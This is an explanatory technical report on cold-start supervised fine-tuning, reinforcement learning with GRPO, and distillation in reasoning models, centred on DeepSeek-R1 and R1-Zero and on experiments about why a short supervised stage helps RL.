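# Cold-start supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning in reasoning models, and the mixing of distilled data

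## What are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, sometimes at a length of thousands of words, before it gives an answer. Developers build most reasoning models in three steps. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which predicts how a text continues. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to reproduce worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-known reasoning model built this way is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used the term "cold start" for SFT on long reasoning examples that prepares a model for RL, and many others have adopted the term.

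Researchers disagree about how much each step contributes to the finished model's ability. Much of the disagreement is about what SFT and RL change in a model and how to measure the result.

### From base model to worked example

One problem in Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training (the training that follows pre-training), is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A base model given the primes problem may solve it or may continue with another quiz question, since both are plausible continuations. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models often gave badly formatted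 or nonsensical responses when the prompt contained no examples. With enough attempts, the same models produced correct solutions to hard problems.

The supervised stage supplies a finished example: a question x and a target text y. For reasoning models y is a reasoning trace followed by the answer. In the primes problem the trace goes through the numbers from 2 upward, keeps the primes, adds them one at a time (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, and so on to 58 + 19 = 77) and puts 77 in a box at the end. Training then adjusts the model to lower a single number, the loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the example's tokens, averaged over the dataset. For one example:

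loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the example's token at position t, given the question and the example's earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. SFT therefore makes its largest corrections on tokens the model would almost never have written.

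The formula doesn't measure whether the text is correct or whether the student could have produced it. A trace that counted 1 as a prime and arrived at 78 would pull the model toward 78 just as strongly as a correct trace would pull it toward the right answer. The model also continues only from the example's earlier tokens, never from its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers call this off-policy training, where "policy" is the RL word for a model's way of choosing its next token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) connects this problem to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε on the expert's path can, in the worst case, grow into a total error of order εT² over T steps, because one mistake takes the learner to situations the examples never covered. T is large here, since the maths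 examples in the big supervised set for DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

### Distillation and rejection sampling

People can write reasoning traces by hand, but most traces in use come from other models. Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In its classical form, the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position, so it also learns which alternatives the teacher gave nearly as much probability. Reasoning datasets usually contain only the teacher's text. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the same objective, so ordinary SFT on a teacher's traces counts as distillation. It also doesn't require access to the teacher's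 probabilities.

Teacher models make mistakes, so developers usually filter their answers by rejection sampling, which means drawing many answers to each problem and keeping only those that pass a check. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, drew between 32 and 256 responses per maths problem from a teacher and kept those whose final answer matched the known one. The teacher can also be an earlier version of the same model, as when DeepSeek applied rejection sampling to a partly trained version of R1.

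The filter checks only the final answer, so traces with faulty reasoning can pass. For example, a trace that omits 7 from the primes and then adds 7 too many still reaches the correct answer, 77, and enters the dataset. Hard problems also contribute fewer examples than easy ones unless someone corrects for this. With 64 attempts per problem, a teacher might produce 4 correct traces for a hard problem and 60 for an easy one.

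### Reinforcement learning with an answer checker

In the RL stage, the model receives the primes question without a worked example and writes several complete answers, called rollouts. A program extracts the final number from each and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used this method for R1's maths questions and left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. Its rule-based scheme in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated markers.

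Rewards alone do not say how good a rollout was for that problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL method, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect, and this network is usually about as large as the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with it and compares each rollout with the others for the same question:

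advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question. Suppose 4 of the 16 reach the correct answer, 77. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of the rollouts with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A correct rollout has a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only 1 of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, and each wrong rollout would have an advantage of −0.26.

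When all 16 rollouts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that call external tools, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. According to Lambert, many developers test the questions beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

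GRPO limits how much one update can change the model. It computes the ratio of the rollout's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a set range around 1. DeepSeek's version also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but Qian and colleagues left this penalty out.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout lists the primes correctly but gets the last addition wrong, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including the correct ones. Thinking Machines calls this feedback sparse because a rollout conveys the same small amount of information however long it is. The other difference from SFT, which matters more for the argument about where reasoning ability comes from, is that RL trains the model on text it wrote itself. A line of reasoning that never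 appears in a rollout therefore can't earn a reward, a restriction SFT doesn't have.

### On-policy distillation

It is possible to keep the student's own text and still give feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation the student writes the rollout, and the teacher, reading the same prefix, reports how probable it finds each token the student chose. In the version that Thinking Machines used, the penalty at each token is

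log p(student) − log p(teacher)

and its average over the student's writing is a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree everywhere. Suppose the student writes "1 is prime", having given "prime" a probability of 0.5 where the teacher gives it 0.01. The penalty is log 50 ≈ 3.9, and it falls on that word. The additions that follow may all be sound, and then the teacher has little to object to, even in the final 78. Thinking Machines saw this pattern with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The penalties landed on the tokens that opened the misleading phrases, and the wrong final answer escaped because everything before it made it predictable.

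Thinking Machines compares the methods to learning chess. RL is like playing games without a coach and being told only who won. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster reach positions that a novice never sees. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the learner's own moves. On-policy distillation can also take much less computation than RL. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who started with a student model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6% with 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with 1,800 hours.

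However, the student in those runs had already been through SFT on teacher text, and Thinking Machines likewise trained its own student on 400,000 examples first. Song and Zheng explain that this helps because a penalty on a bad token does not identify a better one. The correction raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so a continuation that is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student gets little direct help. The teacher can also be a poor guide when the text so far contains a kind of mistake it would not have made. Some recent large models use on-policy distillation with several specialist teachers at once.

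### Pass@k and entropy

Ordinary accuracy, pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 64 and c = 4, pass@1 is 1 − 60/64 = 6.25%. For k = 16 the fraction comes to about 0.31, so pass@16 is about 69%. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.0625)¹⁶ gives 64%; Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

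A benchmark score averages these values over many problems, so pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. A model that solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 above 99%. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues measured a milder shift like this in Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a held-out set of competition problems, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In mathematics, a high pass@k can include lucky guesses, because only the final answer is checked. Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed in programming when the code must pass a set of tests.

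Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. For one position, it is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. After "58 + 19 =", a competent model puts nearly all its probability on 77, so the entropy is close to zero. If four opening words were equally likely at the start of a solution, the entropy there would be log 4 ≈ 1.39. Researchers usually report the average over all positions.

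RL depends on this spread. If a model's 16 rollouts are nearly identical, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the advantages vanish. RL also tends to reduce the spread. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.22 after RL, compared with about 0.47 for the base model under the same sampling settings. Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in entropy. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), an experiment in which another model graded the answers, SFT and on-policy distillation brought students to similar scores, but the SFT students had much lower entropy and gained less from the RL that followed. Higher entropy is not always better, though. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities, also raises entropy, but the base model in Yue and colleagues' tests lost accuracy at temperatures above 1.

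### Two meanings of "cold start"

Some papers use "cold start" to mean RL without a prior supervised stage, rather than the supervised stage itself. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) defines the cold-start setting as GRPO without the SFT warm-up. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), on a Chinese social platform's search engine, describes "RL from a cold start" as unstable and proposes SFT as the remedy. The two uses probably have a common origin. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek collected its long examples to stabilize the "early cold start phase" of RL, so the term for that phase seems to have become the name of the supervised stage added to stabilize it.

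This ambiguity can lead readers to draw the opposite conclusion from a result. In Qian and colleagues' tables, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model labeled "GRPO Cold Start" scores 58.4% on a test of tool use, against 39.3% for the same model given SFT on 400 examples before GRPO. A reader who knows the phrase from DeepSeek would think the supervised stage had helped, but the higher score belongs to the model trained without one. This report uses "cold start" only for the supervised stage on long reasoning examples before RL, and "zero-RL" for RL applied directly to a base model. Qian and colleagues' higher-scoring model fits neither term, since it started from a version of Qwen that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

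## What did DeepSeek find when it trained with and without a cold start?

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from one base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The base model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly, without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek-R1's training began with a cold start, followed by three more stages.

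DeepSeek described the work twice, in the January 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1* and in a *Nature* paper that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The two accounts give different reasons for the cold start and different scores for R1-Zero on the main maths test. The difference in scores affects how useful the cold start appears to have been.

### R1-Zero

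DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the supervised stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. It used a short prompt template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, along with rule-based rewards for correctness and format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step.

Over that time, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

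The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one response, an intermediate version stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait," flagged an "aha moment" and started again. DeepSeek had three people choose a list of reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and rose sharply after step 8,000.

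These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum rollout length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, so some of the late change probably came from the higher limit.

R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's training on both languages. Its responses often lacked formatting, and the part after the trace gave only the final answer. The reward did not discourage any of this. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its output, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and the base model scored 58.6%.

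### The stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and named the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long reasoning examples. This produced Dev1.
2. **RL on reasoning.** DeepSeek applied GRPO to Dev1, much as it had for R1-Zero, and added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This produced Dev2.
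3. **A second round of SFT.** DeepSeek collected solutions from Dev2 by rejection sampling, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the resulting set of about 800,000. This produced Dev3.
4. **RL on all kinds of request.** DeepSeek trained Dev3 for another 1,700 steps, and the result was R1. Rewards from models that predict human preferences came in only for the last 400 steps. With more of that training, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

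Stage 3 starts again from V3-Base, not from the cold-started model's parameters. The cold start therefore influenced R1 only through the text that Dev2 generated for the second round of SFT.

The cold start did not stop the model from mixing languages either. DeepSeek saw the problem again during the RL that followed, so it added the language reward. To test the reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas they became steadily less consistent without it. Maths accuracy was about the same with the reward, but coding accuracy was slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted that loss to make the traces easier to read.

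### How DeepSeek made the cold-start examples

DeepSeek's January report mentions several ways of producing the cold-start examples: prompting models with a long worked solution, asking them directly for reflection and verification, and cleaning up R1-Zero's own output. The supplement describes a procedure centred on R1-Zero.

DeepSeek first collected thousands of varied reasoning problems and sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0, which it considered relatively high. It kept traces with a correct final answer and a readable format. It used a computer algebra program to compare mathematical answers and simple rules to remove traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

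Human annotators then rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek put these examples into a prompt so that a language model could convert more traces the same way, and people checked the results a second time. Each trace had to start by making sense of the problem, include reflection and verification, and use the first person. In the primes problem, a bare list of sums might become "I need the primes below 20, so I'll start with 2." DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose chat model, to translate traces into the language of the question and write a clean solution after each one. It told the model not to include any reasoning step in the solution that was missing from the trace.

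DeepSeek gathered programming problems from the contest sites Codeforces (5,151) and AtCoder (2,504). The sites do not publish their test cases, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest those that exposed known wrong solutions. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write very short traces to keep the responses concise.

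The cold start thus depended on a completed zero-RL run. Dev1 mostly imitated reasoning that R1-Zero had arrived at through RL, after people and another model had changed its wording, language and layout, rather than solutions that people wrote from scratch. Because it needed the R1-Zero run, the cold start also took more compute than its size suggests. DeepSeek reports 5,000 processor-hours for creating the supervised data and 41,000 for training R1, but the R1-Zero run that supplied the traces took 101,000.

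### The 800,000 examples

The second supervised set was far larger. About 600,000 of its examples were reasoning problems that Dev2 had solved. DeepSeek now included questions whose answers a simple rule could not check, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare those answers with reference answers. DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and came partly from the data DeepSeek had used for V3.

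| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Maths and code make up about 75% of the examples and, because their traces are long, about 92% of the tokens.

DeepSeek used the same settings for both rounds of SFT. It went through the data two or three times in batches of 128 examples, each up to 32,768 tokens long. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell gradually from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. At that batch size, one pass through the large set takes about 6,300 updates. DeepSeek says only that the cold-start set contained thousands of examples. If it had 5,000, one pass would take about 40 updates.

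### Did the cold start lower maths scores?

The *Nature* paper reports scores for every stage, and the table below gives a selection. CNMO is a Chinese national mathematics olympiad for high schools, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
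|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points below it on CNMO. Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, so these gaps don't show that the cold start damaged a capable model. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, so the cold start seems to have raised the score by more than 40 points, though not as far as 10,400 steps of RL had. DeepSeek attributes the shortfall to the small size of the cold-start set.

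RL then recovered most of the difference on AIME and about half of it on CNMO. R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME, but 9.3 points behind on CNMO and 4.3 behind on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek marks R1-Zero's lead on both tests as statistically significant. R1-Zero, which had no cold start, scored highest of the five models on these two difficult reasoning tests.

In programming, unlike maths, Dev1 already beat R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench, and on problems of medium difficulty it led by 73% to 59%. The size of the cold-start set can't explain this difference, since the same examples left Dev1 behind in maths and ahead in code. Formatting may explain part of it, because the scoring program looks for code inside a marked block and R1-Zero's formatting was unreliable. But formatting can't explain all the results, because Dev1 did worse than R1-Zero on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing,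 scoring 6.7% against 12.2%.

The fairest way to judge the cold start is to compare R1-Zero with Dev2, because both came from V3-Base and had RL on reasoning problems. R1-Zero was ahead by 3.9 points on AIME, but the two runs differed in more than the cold start. Dev2 had the language reward, which slightly lowers performance, and a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout throughout. It also had much less RL. All of R1's training took 41,000 processor-hours, so Dev2 used at most about two-fifths as many as R1-Zero. Dev2 still reached 74.0% with that much less computation, which fits the idea that a cold start makes RL faster, a possibility DeepSeek had raised in January. Testing it would require two runs with the same settings and the same amount of computation.

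The answer also depends on which AIME score one uses for R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave 71.0% in its January report and 77.9% in the later paper, though the MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench scores were the same in both. Dev2 looks better than R1-Zero if one uses the January score, but worse if one uses the later one. In the January report, DeepSeek also claimed better performance than R1-Zero as an advantage of the cold start, but it was comparing R1-Zero with the finished R1, which had also been trained on 800,000 further examples and given a second round of RL.

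DeepSeek trained Dev3 from V3-Base using only supervised examples. It scored 78.1% on AIME, as good as R1-Zero and better than Dev2, the model that wrote its reasoning examples. Dev3 could outscore Dev2 because rejection sampling removed Dev2's wrong answers from the training data. The last round of RL added only 1.7 points on AIME and mostly improved responses to general requests, raising the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6. So once RL had produced a good enough model to imitate, supervised training could reproduce nearly all of R1's ability in competition maths.

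### Reinforcement learning and distillation in a smaller model

DeepSeek made a more direct comparison between RL and imitation with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples, with no RL. The distilled copy won on every test:

| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
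|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

RL alone brought the model to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that a smaller model gains more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from its own RL, and at lower cost. Distillation is cheaper only for someone who already has the stronger model, because the comparison leaves out the cost of training it.

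Neither copy had a cold start, although people sometimes cite this result in favour of cold starts. One copy was trained only with RL and the other only on examples. Testing the cold start would require a third copy, trained on the examples first and then with RL. DeepSeek wrote in January that RL on its distilled models brought significant further gains, but it didn't include the scores and invited others to explore the question.

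DeepSeek's results with still smaller models are mixed. Early in the project, it tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek therefore advises researchers who want to study RL without examples to use large models. But Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 RL updates, while the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have learned from o1's output. This result suggests that size can't be the only factor. Qwen2-Math had specialized in mathematics before RL began, which may have helped.

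### Why DeepSeek used a cold start, and how others cite it

In January 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it used the cold start to prevent an unstable early phase of RL. In the supplement eight months later, it called the motivation "primarily product-driven" because users find a reasoning trace more engaging when it reads like a person's first-person thoughts. It conceded that this style may lead to unwarranted trust. In the same supplement, DeepSeek wrote that SFT "may impede" a model's ability to explore and develop good ways of reasoning.

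DeepSeek could have wanted both steady training and readable output. Its remark about exploration rests on the argument that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them learns to leave these out as well. This objection hardly applies to R1's own cold start, which used R1-Zero's traces and kept the reflection in. DeepSeek does acknowledge that making the raw traces more human may have lost some of their potential. R1-Zero's lead on CNMO and GPQA Diamond is consistent with such a loss, but R1-Zero's longer training could also explain it. DeepSeek still calls both SFT and RL indispensable to its pipeline, with SFT covering tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define.

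Other authors drew a simpler lesson from DeepSeek's work, that a cold start helps. Soon after the January report, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* predicted that most researchers would skip the R1-Zero step, because DeepSeek had made clear that the cold start improves the final model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which proposes training on maths before other subjects, justifies its own cold start partly by noting that even the DeepSeek-R1 line includes supervised components. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, cites R1 and Qwen3 as support for putting imitation before RL. These sources describe what developers do accurately, but they are weaker evidence that the order is necessary, because a company may follow it for the sake of its product, as DeepSeek says it did.

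*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says DeepSeek added the cold start because RL on the base model is unstable and leads to degenerate output, such as mixed languages and repetitive loops. R1-Zero did mix languages, and DeepSeek had to filter its traces for repetition. But R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold over 10,400 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a failed run. The language mixing also came back after the cold start, and the clearest reports of repetition concern DeepSeek's smaller models. The guide adds that DeepSeek deliberately kept the cold-start set small so that the model could develop its own style during RL. The *Nature* paper gives the small size as the reason Dev1 fell behind.

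R1-Zero shows that a cold start isn't necessary for high scores on checkable problems, at least with a base model as large and capable as V3-Base. R1, which had a cold start, also scores high, and its whole pipeline produces a far more usable model. Comparing the two can't show whether the cold start itself makes the final model reason better, because DeepSeek never reports an R1 built without one.

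*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect, although it concerns models that search for information and answer questions. It compares RL from a base model with RL from a cold-started version of the same model. Both reached about the same final accuracy, but some runs from the base model collapsed partway and began to produce garbled commands that the search tool could not execute. The paper reports no such collapse after a cold start. This result supports the reason DeepSeek gave in January, that a cold start steadies RL, but shows no sign of the higher performance that DeepSeek also claimed.

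## Why does a short supervised stage help reinforcement learning, and when can it be skipped?

A supervised stage could help the RL that follows in at least four ways. It may help the model solve enough problems that RL has correct answers to reward. It may teach the model to format its answers so the checker can read them. It may teach the model to check its work and backtrack when an approach fails. It may also keep training from collapsing. Papers often credit a cold start with several of these effects, but some experiments separate them.

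### Enough correct answers to learn from

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its rollouts succeed or all fail. Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 16 rollouts include at least one success and at least one failure is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

The last column of the table applies this to a batch of 32 questions, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, assuming all 32 are equally hard.

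| Success rate p | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Useful questions per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 26 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 4.8 |

At p = 0.001, about 60% of batches would contain no useful question. The formula is close to 16p when p is small, so a supervised stage that makes the model ten times as likely to succeed gives RL about ten times as many useful questions. More sampling could have the same effect, but at p = 0.001 it would take about 1,700 rollouts per question to match 16 rollouts at p = 0.1. SFT on a few thousand examples usually takes much less compute.

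The p in the formula applies to a single question, and an average can hide large differences between questions. A model that averages 5% might solve a tenth of the questions half the time and the rest never. RL can still start on that tenth, and what the model learns there may help it start solving others.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to every candidate problem and kept only problems with 1 to 15 correct answers. On a set of graph puzzles, their models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters never succeeded in 16 attempts. The researchers saw no usable signal for RL in these results, so they ran the graph-puzzle experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters instead.

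Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, varied the length of the supervised stage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to fill in Sudoku grids with six empty cells. The model gave one move at a time, without written reasoning, and earned a reward only if it completed the whole grid. They saved copies of the model at five points during SFT and started a separate RL run from each copy. The reward stayed at zero throughout the run that started from the copy saved after 21% of the SFT steps.

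The all-or-nothing reward helps explain this. If the model gets each move right 30% of the time, it completes six in a row about 0.07% of the time. At 70% per move, it completes all six about 12% of the time. SFT can therefore steadily improve single moves for a long time before RL has any successes to learn from.

When RL started after 43% of the SFT steps, models that were shown the current grid began to improve. The usual kind of model, which is shown the starting grid and a list of its moves so far, still received no reward. Even with the full SFT run before RL, its reward never reached the level that a model shown only the current grid reached from the 43% checkpoint.

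In another experiment, Yuan and Xie skipped SFT and gave the model feedback on every move, using a program that could calculate how good each move was. The version that saw only the current grid solved 83.4% of the Sudokus, compared with 86.0% after SFT and RL with the ordinary reward. The version that saw only its past moves solved 28.9%, compared with 0.0% after SFT and ordinary RL. This is good evidence that SFT helped here mainly by producing successes, since the model could learn without it when feedback didn't depend on them. However, few real tasks come with a program that can identify the best move.

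A few successes after SFT are also not always enough for RL to work well. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one version of Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 0.2% after SFT and another had 0.4%. RL raised the first to 2.3% and the second to 76.1%. Only the second version was given the current board, which must explain much more of the gap than its 0.2-point lead before RL.

### Output format

A checker can reward a final answer only if it can find it, so a model that puts correct answers in the wrong place gets no credit for them. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how little a supervised stage needs to teach beyond the answer format. They used OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

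They first collected wrong traces from a trial run and sorted the mistakes into six types:

- arithmetic slips
- numbers that came from nowhere
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a genuine number from the problem in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a missing step

A program then put mistakes of these types into correct solutions and carried each wrong value through to the end. Misra and colleagues also varied the position of the mistake, the share of corrupted examples (from 10% to 100%), and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. This produced 361 training sets, including one clean set.

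SFT on corrupted examples lowered average accuracy, from 43.61% with clean examples to 13.80% when every example was corrupted. GRPO then removed nearly all of this gap. Models from all 361 sets ended at around 60%, and the worst scored only 1.83 points below the 60.71% of the model that had started with clean examples.

Misra and colleagues then removed almost all the mathematics from the examples. Each of these "form-only" examples was a single addition written in three lines, with the correct markers around the reasoning and the answer. In the corrupted version, the sum was also wrong, and one example gives 655 + 115 as 26. GRPO reached 69.30% after SFT on eight of these corrupted examples, compared with 35.00% without any SFT. The supervised stage consisted of eight updates, from four passes through the data in batches of four, which can hardly have taught the model to solve word problems.

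The 34-point difference probably reflects formatting more than reasoning. The scoring program accepted an answer only in the exact required form, and Misra and colleagues describe the traces from GRPO alone as poorly formatted. Their main measure was pass@2, and the gap narrows with more attempts. At pass@32, GRPO alone reaches 80.1%, and the other models improve on that by less than 10 points. A shortage of correct answers doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because the base model already solved 22% of the problems in one attempt. At that success rate, a group of eight rollouts, the number used in this study, would contain both right and wrong answers 86% of the time.

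Eight correct sums led to only 60.93%. There is no clear reason why training on wrong sums should work better than training on right ones, so some of that difference is probably chance. But the finding doesn't depend on one lucky set, because nearly all the form-only sets, of 8 to 256 examples, beat all 361 sets of full solutions. Misra and colleagues suspect that the much longer training on full solutions, about 6,900 updates, left the model less able to explore. They suggest developers could worry less about errors in the traces they use for SFT. That advice goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one small model and problems that take only a few steps.

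There is also a limit to how wrong the examples can be. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, shuffled sets of worked puzzle solutions that had prepared a model well for RL, so that each question came with the solution to a different one. The layout was unchanged, but accuracy after RL was 0.0% on all three puzzles. The models had learned to give an answer unrelated to the question, and RL could not undo this. The wrong sums in Misra and colleagues' experiment at least used the numbers from the question, and the model saw only eight such sums.

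Format is a bigger obstacle when a model has to use tools. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base to answer questions with a search engine. Each search request had to be a structured record of the tool's name and inputs, inside special markers, which the base model had not learned to write. When RL started without SFT, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell during training, and a growing share of responses reached the length limit. Wang and colleagues therefore used SFT on successful examples to teach the format first. The search agents in the previous section that collapsed without a cold start are a similar case.

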